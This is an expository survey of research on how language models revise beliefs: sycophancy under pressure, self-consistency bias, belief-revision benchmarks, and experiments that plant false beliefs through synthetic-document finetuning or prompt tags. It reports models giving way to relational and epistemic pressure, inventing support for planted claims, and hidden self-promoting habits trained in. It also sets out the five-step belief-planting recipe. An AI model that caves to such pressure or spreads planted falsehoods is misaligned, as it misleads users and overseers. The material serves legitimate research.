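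(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400, or about 56%.

The model's confidence should fall from 75% to 56%, but it should keep its answer. It would be ignoring good evidence if it stayed at 75%, and overreacting if it fell to 30% and switched answers.

Suppose a user says "Trust me, it's the other one", and would say so equally often whether the model was right or wrong. The remark is no evidence, so the model's credence in its answer should stay at 75%. Real pushback usually carries a little information. If users asked "Are you sure?" twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones, the question should halve the odds from 3:1 to 1.5:1, which is a credence of 60%.

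Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models learned it during post-training from human raters, who preferred agreeable answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards a user's belief than the belief's value as evidence justifies. By this definition, a model that accepts a pharmacist's correction about a drug may be updating correctly rather than being sycophantic.

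### Pressure without evidence

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would give up five well-established claims: that the earth is round, that the Apollo moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a statement contradicting one of these claims, which the model rejected. The researchers then used four kinds of pressure.

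| Kind of pressure | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Argues that the model has no real knowledge, only patterns from its training text |
| Relational | Asks the model to trust the user as a friend or partner |
| Concession exploitation | Uses the model's earlier admissions to demand bigger ones |
| Meta-argumentative | Criticises the way the model argues instead of answering its arguments |

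The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one. They did not count admissions of uncertainty alone, or answers that the model explicitly framed as hypothetical. They ran each test five times in fresh conversations and recorded the model as giving way if it did so at least once.

The researchers first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Relational pressure was enough to make all eight give way, usually within three to eight turns. Some denied evolution after agreeing that they and the researcher were partners who needed shared beliefs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat withdrew the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 after the researchers had them apply their earlier concessions about certainty to arithmetic.

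In February 2026 the researchers repeated the tests on eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of these models recognised the appeals to friendship as manipulative and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Others still gave in, including DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, which said that the earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". On the models that resisted, the researchers tried philosophical arguments about whether a language model can know anything, then attacks on the model's style of arguing, and eventually got every model to abandon a claim.

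The newer models' resistance may be partly due to deliberate training. OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic has described training a later model, Opus 4.7, on artificial examples of users pushing back. But Sokol and colleagues did not test what caused the difference between the two groups.

The researchers led GPT-4o to doubt the moon landings in two steps. First, they pressed it to admit that its convictions were statistical products of its training text rather than grounded knowledge. Then they argued that, without real knowledge, it could not be sure about the landings. GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that the landings were fake, though it did not say that they were.

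The first step is partly right. In one challenge, the researchers pointed out that if the training text had overwhelmingly denied a claim, the model would deny it just as steadily and would have no way to notice if the text was wrong. This is the problem of errors that every writer shares. But the model's credence in the Moon landings should depend on how likely the actual text would be if the landings had been faked. Thousands of engineers would have had to keep the secret, and the Soviet Union, which had strong reason to expose a hoax, would have had to miss it or stay silent. Learning that its belief came from text gives the model no new information about these probabilities.

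The argument could justify a small, general doubt. If one in a thousand claims as well supported as the moon landings turns out to be false, a model that had never considered this might reasonably lower its credence in the landings to 99.9%. In another challenge, the researchers demanded that the model lower its credence to 50% or suspend judgment, but nothing they said supported that figure.

Sokol and colleagues infer that none of the five claims functioned as a core belief, meaning one that a reasoner protects because many others depend on it. Their challenges contained no evidence against any particular claim, so a model that ended up sincerely asserting that the earth is flat had clearly moved too much. The inference about core beliefs is weaker, because a belief can be more protected than others and still give way to twenty well-chosen challenges. To show that a model doesn't protect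 its central beliefs, the researchers would also have had to challenge peripheral ones, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, and find that they gave way no sooner. The most peripheral of their five claims, Madrid's status as a capital, is still tied to a great deal of other knowledge.

The models may also have been pretending to agree. After GPT-4o agreed that the earth was flat, it described a sun circling like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room, but it may have been telling a story to please the user rather than describing what it now accepted. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical, but the models could still have pretended without saying so. The researchers could have tested this by asking for the shortest air route from Santiago to Sydney later in the same conversation, because a model that had really revised its belief would have to plan the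 route on a flat map.

Sokol and colleagues observe that the models held out while they had rebuttals and gave way when they ran out. People often keep a belief even when they cannot rebut an argument against it. For example, someone who cannot find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 2 still concludes that there is one. None of the models did this at the point where it gave way, but that is partly true by definition, since a model that did so would not have counted as giving way. The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, so the study cannot show that people would have done better.

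The study doesn't measure how often models give way, because it counts one failure in five runs the same as five failures. It also doesn't test for the opposite error, where a model fails to change its mind when it should. A model that never changed its mind, and so kept saying that Keir Starmer was prime minister after he had left office, would have passed every test.

### A model's own answer and other people's

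*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of the errors by comparing models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked one of the latitudes, and asked for a final answer. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary its stated accuracy and its choice.

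They also sometimes hid Gemma's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx". When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its mind 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

Both figures reflect errors. Gemma's confidence rose by about 21 points when it saw its own answer, even without advice, though the answer contained no new information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. In the earlier example, a drop of that size would take the model from 75% to about 27% instead of 56%, so it would switch answers when it should not. Supporting advice raised its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

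With two possible answers, an ideal reasoner switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds, with its first answer hidden, were much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was less than 77% sure, it usually followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on such questions.

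The researchers concluded that Gemma stuck to its visible answers to stay consistent with itself, after ruling out some simpler explanations. It was not just copying the answers, because when they asked which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong first answer, Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time. It also did not favour every answer it could see, because the effect vanished when they attributed the first answer to another model.

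They suspect that training on human preferences made the models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this. They argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain the results, because a sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both the attachment to their own answers and the overreaction to opposing advice.

Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the models they tested were already old by then. Newer models show some of the same behavior. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, GPT-5.5 resisted a contradicting document more if it had answered the question itself in an earlier turn. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" often made Claude drop its recommended price and adopt one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT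 revised its recommendations more cautiously.

A news story about Prime Minister Burnham is equally good evidence whether a model reads it before or after naming Starmer as prime minister. If the model behaves like Gemma, the story will affect it less once it has named Starmer.

### Conclusions that depend on changed premises

Other researchers give a model some premises, let it draw a conclusion, and then change the premises. They can work out exactly which conclusions should change.

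Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R from a classic psychology experiment. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises:

- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
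- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The first suggests that the library might close, so most people withdraw the conclusion. The second only gives her another reason to study, so the conclusion stands. The researchers scored each model by averaging its accuracy on cases where the conclusion should change with its accuracy on cases where it should not.

The best of about 30 models tested scored around 50%. A model that never changed its conclusion would get the same score, because it would be right whenever the conclusion should stand and wrong whenever it should change. Many of the smaller models almost never changed their conclusions. Models that were better at changing their conclusions when they should tended to be worse at keeping them when they should. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference.

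But the answer key is debatable. The question asked what necessarily followed if all the premises were true, and in strict logic the woman will still study late, because the first two premises guarantee it. To give the answer marked correct, a model had to read the premise about the library as a hint that an earlier premise had an unstated exception. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct deductions. The models tested are also old. The strongest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet.

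Later tests avoid this ambiguity by removing or replacing premises. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds and removes facts and rules over several turns of a conversation, and the models tested often failed to keep their conclusions consistent with the latest version. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one small edit to a set of premises and asks whether the old conclusion still holds. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 67% of the original questions right but only 47% of the revised ones. When the conclusion should have changed, it kept the old one 60% of the time. There were only 30 cases, so the figures are rough.

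*AGM-Bench* judges models against the AGM theory of belief revision. Seven models nearly always accepted new information and avoided contradicting it, but also gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over a series of revisions, they kept some retracted beliefs and lost some unrelated ones. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but their performance declined faster over a series.

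Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, measured both errors in the same models. They used two tasks, finding the fault in an electrical circuit and finding a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. In the number task, suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers rise" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model is told that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. The numbers don't rise, so only the second candidate is still possible. If the researcher then corrects this to say that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the model has to drop the second candidate and bring back the first.

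A program worked out the correct set of candidates after every turn. The researchers counted how often a model changed its set when nothing relevant had changed, failed to change it after a correction, or let irrelevant remarks affect it. In a pilot test of 135 rule-finding problems with irrelevant remarks added, GPT-5.2 made errors on 20.0% of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7%.

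These puzzles measure updating more cleanly than questions about capitals or prime ministers, but they don't involve background knowledge. A model could handle them perfectly, showing that it can keep track of evidence, and still give far too much weight to what it learned in training.

### Predictable changes of mind

Researchers can also look for faulty updating when nobody knows the right answer. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its credence to rise, because if it did, it should already have raised it. Its expected future credence therefore equals its present one:

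E[future credence | present credence] = present credence.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In the adviser example, the model is 75% sure and expects the adviser to agree with it 60% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. Agreement would raise its credence to 87.5%, and disagreement would lower it to 56.25%. The weighted average is 0.60 × 87.5% + 0.40 × 56.25% = 75%.

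He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models have this property as they reason. They gave six models questions about future events, arguments from an online forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a claim. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

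change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence + error.

For a calibrated Bayesian, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, so reasoning moves the model further towards its initial view.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone. For questions about future events it averaged 0.037 per step, so two credences that started 50 points apart would drift about 2 points further apart at each step. For the forum arguments it averaged 0.103, or about 5 points per step. Asking the models to think critically reduced the average over all the tasks only from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated questions about the future, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

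Errors in GPT-4o's estimates probably did not create this pattern. If it overestimated a credence at one step, the next estimate would tend to be lower, which would push the slope below zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to models choosing experiments, and uses still earlier credences to correct for this kind of error. Writing style is a different problem. People often write cautiously at the start of an argument and firmly at the end, and a model that copied this style would seem to grow more confident even if its credence stayed the same.

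A slope of zero also doesn't show that a model updates well. A model that ignored all evidence would have a slope of zero, since its credences would never change. A model that starts out overconfident should have a negative slope when it receives good evidence, because the evidence will usually bring its credences towards the middle.

The biochemistry paper adds a second test, devised by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. For a claim with credence p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. A Bayesian's squared changes in credence should, on average, equal the resulting reduction in uncertainty. In the adviser example, the average squared change is 0.60 × 0.125² + 0.40 × 0.1875², or 0.0234. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.1875 to an average of 0.1641. If a model swings back and forth without learning anything, its squared changes will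 add up to much more than the reduction in its uncertainty. The test can therefore detect overreaction, but a model that never changes its credence also passes.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) objects to holding models to such standards. It argues that nobody has made clear what counts as evidence for a language model, and that further training changes a model from the outside rather than giving it a reason to change its mind. The point about training is persuasive, but a model can also read a report in its context, compare it with what it knows and explain why it accepts or rejects the report. For practical purposes the report is then evidence, whether or not the model is rational in the philosophers' sense.

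### Training models to update by the right amount

Developers could make a model less sycophantic by training it to stick to its answers when challenged, but it might then ignore good corrections too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that methods that reduced sycophancy without specifying how much weight the context deserved also made models less responsive to context in general.

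The alternative is to reward models for changing their minds by the right amount. *BASIL* (2025) measures how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' rule and separates the effect of sycophancy from a reasonable response to what the user says. Finetuning models towards Bayesian updates reduced both sycophancy and departures from Bayes' rule. The paper also found that sycophancy does the most harm in models that already update too much. If a model updates too little, a push towards the user's view can accidentally bring it closer to the right answer.

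He and colleagues describe a related method by Linlu Qiu and others, who trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian's predictions about what a user wants. Before this training, the models did not update properly as they learned more about a user's preferences. Training on right answers alone rewards a model for being certain too early. After one ambiguous clue, a Bayesian might give the right answer a credence of only 40%, and a model trained to imitate it learns how much weight to give the clue.

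Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzles, rewarding it according to how closely its set of surviving candidates matched the correct set. On new puzzles, its rate of unwarranted changes fell from 47% to 6%, and its rate of missed corrections fell from 60% to 8%. These measures are strict, since one error in three attempts counted as a failure. Missed corrections also fell from 63% to 21% on the circuit problems, which the model had not trained on. Telling the untrained model to track its beliefs carefully did not reduce either kind of error.

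Reducing one error therefore doesn't have to increase the other. But Xu and colleagues knew exactly what each piece of evidence implied, and marked it clearly as evidence. In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows exactly how much more likely a user is to dispute a false answer than a true one, so a developer cannot easily calculate the right reward.

Developers can also have another program decide whether to accept a user's correction. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) added a program that stores a small model's claims. It accepts a correction only if the model's confidence in the claim is below 75% or a separate collection of documents supports the correction. For claims already in the store, it accepted 44% of true corrections and 15% of false ones. The system failed several of its other planned tests.

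### Forecasts of events after the cutoff

Questions about events after a model's training data ends are a particularly good test of calibration. The model cannot have memorised the answers, and its answers are checked against what happened rather than against textbooks that may share its mistakes. These questions also test whether the model doubts knowledge that may be out of date.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. At the recent rate of turnover among British prime ministers, one has about a 61% chance of still being in office a year later. A model that gave 61% in many such cases would score about 0.24. A model that always gave 99% would score about 0.38,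 much worse than always saying 50%, even though the outcome it favoured happened more often than not.

The right confidence also depends on how long ago the cutoff was. At the same rate, the chance that there has been no handover falls to about 37% after two years. A model therefore has to estimate today's date before it can decide how much to trust what it learned.

He and colleagues tested models on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs, and the models did badly. In the relationship they fitted for models reasoning alone, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 when changes in credence were unpredictable, and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04, which was close to the average in those tests. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, so these scores don't show how well the models of late 2026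 can forecast.

The link between predictable changes and poor forecasts held after He and colleagues allowed for differences between models and prompts, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model that knows little about a question may both forecast badly and fall back on its first guess. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the model a relevant news report from after its cutoff that doesn't reveal the outcome, and check whether its forecasts improve by as much as the report warrants. The team left tests with new outside evidence for future work.

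## Experiments that train false beliefs into models

When a researcher trains a false claim into a model's weights instead of putting it in a prompt, the claim becomes part of the model's background knowledge. The researcher can then tell the model that it has learned something false and see whether it starts to doubt the claim. Safety researchers use this kind of training to study how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

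### Planting a belief

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on machine-written documents that all assume some claim. Slocum and colleagues used it to plant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
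2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks of specific examples of each.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers put a short marker at the top of each of 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.
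5. They train the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining, but do not penalise it for failing to predict the marker.

The claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
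| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

The researchers then measured "belief depth" by checking how widely the model used the claim, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for genuine knowledge. For comparison, they gave the original model standing instructions asserting the claim, and tried a technique that directly rewrites the weights linking a subject to a fact.

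The researchers tested how widely the model used the baking claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the finetuned model and the instructed model generally used the planted claims in these tasks, except for some egregious claims. Rewriting the weights directly mostly failed. Finetuning on English documents also changed the model's answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

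The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A model seems to connect a claim to the rest of its knowledge when the claim appears in many different contexts during training.

### Telling the model that it has learned something false

In the most direct challenge, the researchers told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false." They asked it to ignore what it had been taught and answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its belief in the planted claims only slightly.

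One of the claims concerned an August 2022 referendum in Kansas, in which 59% of voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. After the warning, the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, citing "verified information". The model that was given the claim only in its instructions dropped it and gave the true result.

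The warning did not specify which belief was false, but a question about Kansas came straight after it, so it should have made the model less sure of the result. If such a warning is 20 times as likely before a question about a planted falsehood as before any other question, a model that was 95% sure should lower its odds from 19:1 to 0.95:1, or about 49%. The factor should be smaller if people often send such warnings to models that have learned nothing false. A model that gave up any belief when told it was false would be as easy to manipulate as the ones that Sokol and colleagues talked out of 2 + 2 = 4.

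First principles are also little help in working out how Kansas voted in a referendum, so the reasonable response was to say that the result was now uncertain. But Slocum and colleagues counted which version of events each answer supported and skipped ambiguous answers. A model might have given the same answer even if the warning had lowered its credence from 95% to 60%. The test therefore shows that the models seldom revised their beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that they did not doubt them.

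The researchers also asked the models to name the false information they had recently learned. Models trained with the marker and the web pages almost never could in a single answer. Models trained without those precautions sometimes could, but they named the planted subject about as often when asked for *true* information they had recently learned, so their answers reflected the subject's prominence rather than any recognition that it was false. Asking about "surprising beliefs" worked much better, probably because the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

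Argument had little effect on most planted beliefs. Over four turns, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the finetuned model that it was wrong. The finetuned model often argued back with details from the invented world. In the Kansas debate, the challenger's main point was that such a narrow result could hardly have had immediate legal effects. Narrow majorities often change laws, so the finetuned model had no good reason to concede.

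Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to examine the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. Its belief in the claims hardly changed as its reasoning grew to 1,200 tokens, after which it mostly repeated itself. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F is commonly recommended but still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that reasoning training gives models little practice in criticising their own firm beliefs. Newer models can reason for much longer, so this result may not apply to them.

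Specific evidence was far more effective than a warning or an argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models often gave up the planted claim. But the models were responding to authoritative text, whether or not it was right. For most kinds of claim, the original model accepted a false account from the search about as readily as the finetuned models accepted a true one.

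Egregious claims were the main exception to this resistance. The finetuned models often rejected these claims when asked to find the errors in a text, or to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. How well planting worked also depended on the probability the original model gave the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A Bayesian would also need more evidence for a less plausible claim, so the models were not simply recording whatever they read last.

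### What probes found

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted claims. The probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. It gave similar results for the model that had only received instructions, even though that model readily dropped the claims under pressure. So this kind of probe cannot distinguish a belief from a claim that a model has accepted for one conversation.

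In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from true statements, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model may still have believed the claims that the probes caught. One probe relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly on how unusual the text was, and the synthetic documents were unusual.

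### Documents that the model could recognise as fake

When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how realistic the documents looked, it rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic. It still absorbed their claims when trained on them. The training also changed the standard by which the model judged the documents. Afterward, it rated them as more realistic, and it rated those for some of the more plausible claims above real web pages.

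The researchers then began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In one version, they also listed the false parts. Models easily spotted this disclaimer when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. But training on the labelled documents instilled the false claims about as well as before, except for the egregious ones. First training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning made no difference either.

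This result is less strange because the training penalty doesn't depend on whether a document is true. A model can predict these documents by learning "cakes bake at 450°F" or by learning "documents with this disclaimer say that cakes bake at 450°F". Only the first lesson carries over to conversations without the disclaimer. In the experiment, the models largely learned the first, even though the second was true.

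The researchers did prevent the belief from forming when they trained a model on conversations in which an instruction described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. Training can therefore teach a model to suppose something without believing it, though in this experiment the model was told to pretend. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented the belief.

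### A model that accepts whatever a tag states

Synthetic document finetuning normally needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim they placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. Each training example was a tagged claim followed by a document that assumed the claim was true, and they trained the model to predict only the document. They included some true claims, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood, and some ordinary requests with no tag.

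An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about claims Qwen3-8B had not trained on, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The models also invented support for the claims. One model had a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history puts its founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a later rebranding.

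These beliefs were less resistant to challenge than ones trained in individually. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model still asserted the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The figure rose to 55% after a further round of training that rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag.

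Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model with a Jacobian lens. This method translates activity in the model's middle layers into the words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce. They took the ten highest-ranked words at each position and counted those related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. Just after the model had read the tag, the average counts were:

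| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, the model trained on tags did not register the false claims as false. It may have believed them, or it may have learned to treat whatever appears in the tag as true for the rest of the text, much as readers accept the events of a novel without believing they happened.

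Most of the evidence suggests that the tag acts as a frame rather than making the model believe the claims. The model went back to the true answer when the researchers removed the tag. The trained models' falsity count, which measures signs of disbelief, was between 0.31 and 0.34 for a set of simple false statements put in the prompt without a tag, but between 0.00 and 0.01 for the same statements inside the tag. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged claims about 90% of the time but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it usually kept track of where the claim had come from. The extra round of training rewarded silence about the tag, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may have taught the model to hide the source of a claim without making it believe the claim more strongly.

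A useful frame is one the model can question. This model questioned its frame about half the time when the user pushed back, but the user gave no details and could just as easily have said the same things about a true claim. A better test would replace the tagged claim with the truth halfway through a conversation. A model that believed the first claim should notice the contradiction, while one that only followed the tag would probably switch without comment.

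### Moving a belief between versions of a model

People normally plant beliefs in a model that has already been through post-training, but a model acquires most of its ordinary background knowledge earlier. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied what difference the order makes. Their method, grafting, trains the base model on the synthetic documents, records how its weights change, and adds that change to the post-trained version:

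grafted weights = post-trained weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before them)

They compared grafting with direct finetuning on five false claims in Qwen3-14B. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column shows how much more probability the model gave to real things being real than to made-up things being real.

| Version | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Separation of real from made-up |
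|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Finetuned directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Direct finetuning made the model more likely to accept as real fictional things that the documents never mentioned, an effect the researchers call reality drift. In a related experiment, they used synthetic documents to give the same model hidden habits, such as promoting itself. The directly finetuned versions gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real, compared with 18% for the grafted versions and 3% for the original model.

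Reality drift complicates the results on belief depth. A model may hold on to a planted claim partly because finetuning has made it worse at recognising made-up things in general. The problem is probably smaller in Slocum and colleagues' experiments because they used a marker. In Nutter and colleagues' test, a similar marker reduced the average probability assigned to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%.

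Nutter and colleagues also trained a base model on synthetic documents and then post-trained it, which is closer to how a model acquires ordinary beliefs. It treated the things invented in the documents as real as strongly as the directly finetuned and grafted versions did, but it showed almost no reality drift. The average probability it gave to other made-up things being real was only 5 points higher than a control model's, while the grafted and directly finetuned versions gave averages of 50% and 61%. The post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Still, the result suggests that a belief learned before post-training can be as firm while distorting the model's other beliefs less. Giving such a model the warning about false training would show whether it is any better at doubting the belief.

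### Learning which sources to trust

A model would absorb fewer errors if it learned less from unreliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on "definitions" that linked aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first string always agreed with other training examples, and definitions with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first string linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

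In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were right. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had included the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for favoring those definitions, so the first stage had changed how it learned.

The effect was small, first noticeable in models with about a billion weights and stronger in larger ones. On one test, though, the model learned more from definitions with a string it had never seen than from those with the reliable string, and the researchers could not explain why. With the usual word order, a probe also failed to recover which string had introduced an alias. The model had learned more from the better source, apparently without keeping a usable record of which source it was. If so, it could not later doubt everything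 it had learned from a source that proved unreliable.

Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this habit in their much larger model. The model absorbed the false claims equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. The results are compatible because the strings predicted the truth perfectly, while an institution's name is only a rough guide. Models do take some account of the source when information appears in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

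Developers could label the sources of training data. *DebugLM* (2026) trains models on data with source tags, so that a model outputs an answer together with the name of the dataset behind it. The model or its developer could then trace a doubtful belief to its origin.

A model also has to use the labels sensibly. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) changed the trust labels on pieces of evidence without changing the text. When the labels became less favourable, the models nearly always grew less confident and asked for more searches, as they should. But 13 to 40% of the changes in verdict were complete reversals, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. Learning that a source is unreliable is a reason to be less sure of what it said, but not to believe the opposite. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts did not prevent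 these reversals.

### From one planted belief to a whole corpus

Planted beliefs are easier to doubt than ordinary ones in some ways and harder in others. The model that learned the wrong result in Kansas had already seen the right one in pretraining, which gave it an alternative to the planted claim. It would have no such alternative to an error that every writer shares. But the planted claim was also harder to doubt because it came last in training and was supported by 40,000 documents, none of which disputed it. Models usually came to believe a planted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is less than a millionth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, but few ordinary claims get so much uninterrupted repetition.

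The planted beliefs were also isolated facts. A model that fails to doubt a baking temperature after a warning might still doubt a broader assumption, such as that its training text describes the present.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, which comes closer to the case of a whole corpus. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that merely reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned it 59.0%, partly filtering out the errors, but smaller models did not filter them out. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and no model of any size preferred the correct solution.

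A natural explanation is that random errors are hard to predict, whereas a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as a true one. Krestnikov ran two experiments to confirm this, but neither did. One false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, was an exception to the main result: the model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. But later tests on models with up to 3 billion weights supported the main result. When the model could learn which wrong answer would appear, the correct solution's share fell from about 5 points above the 50% baseline to about 7 points below it.

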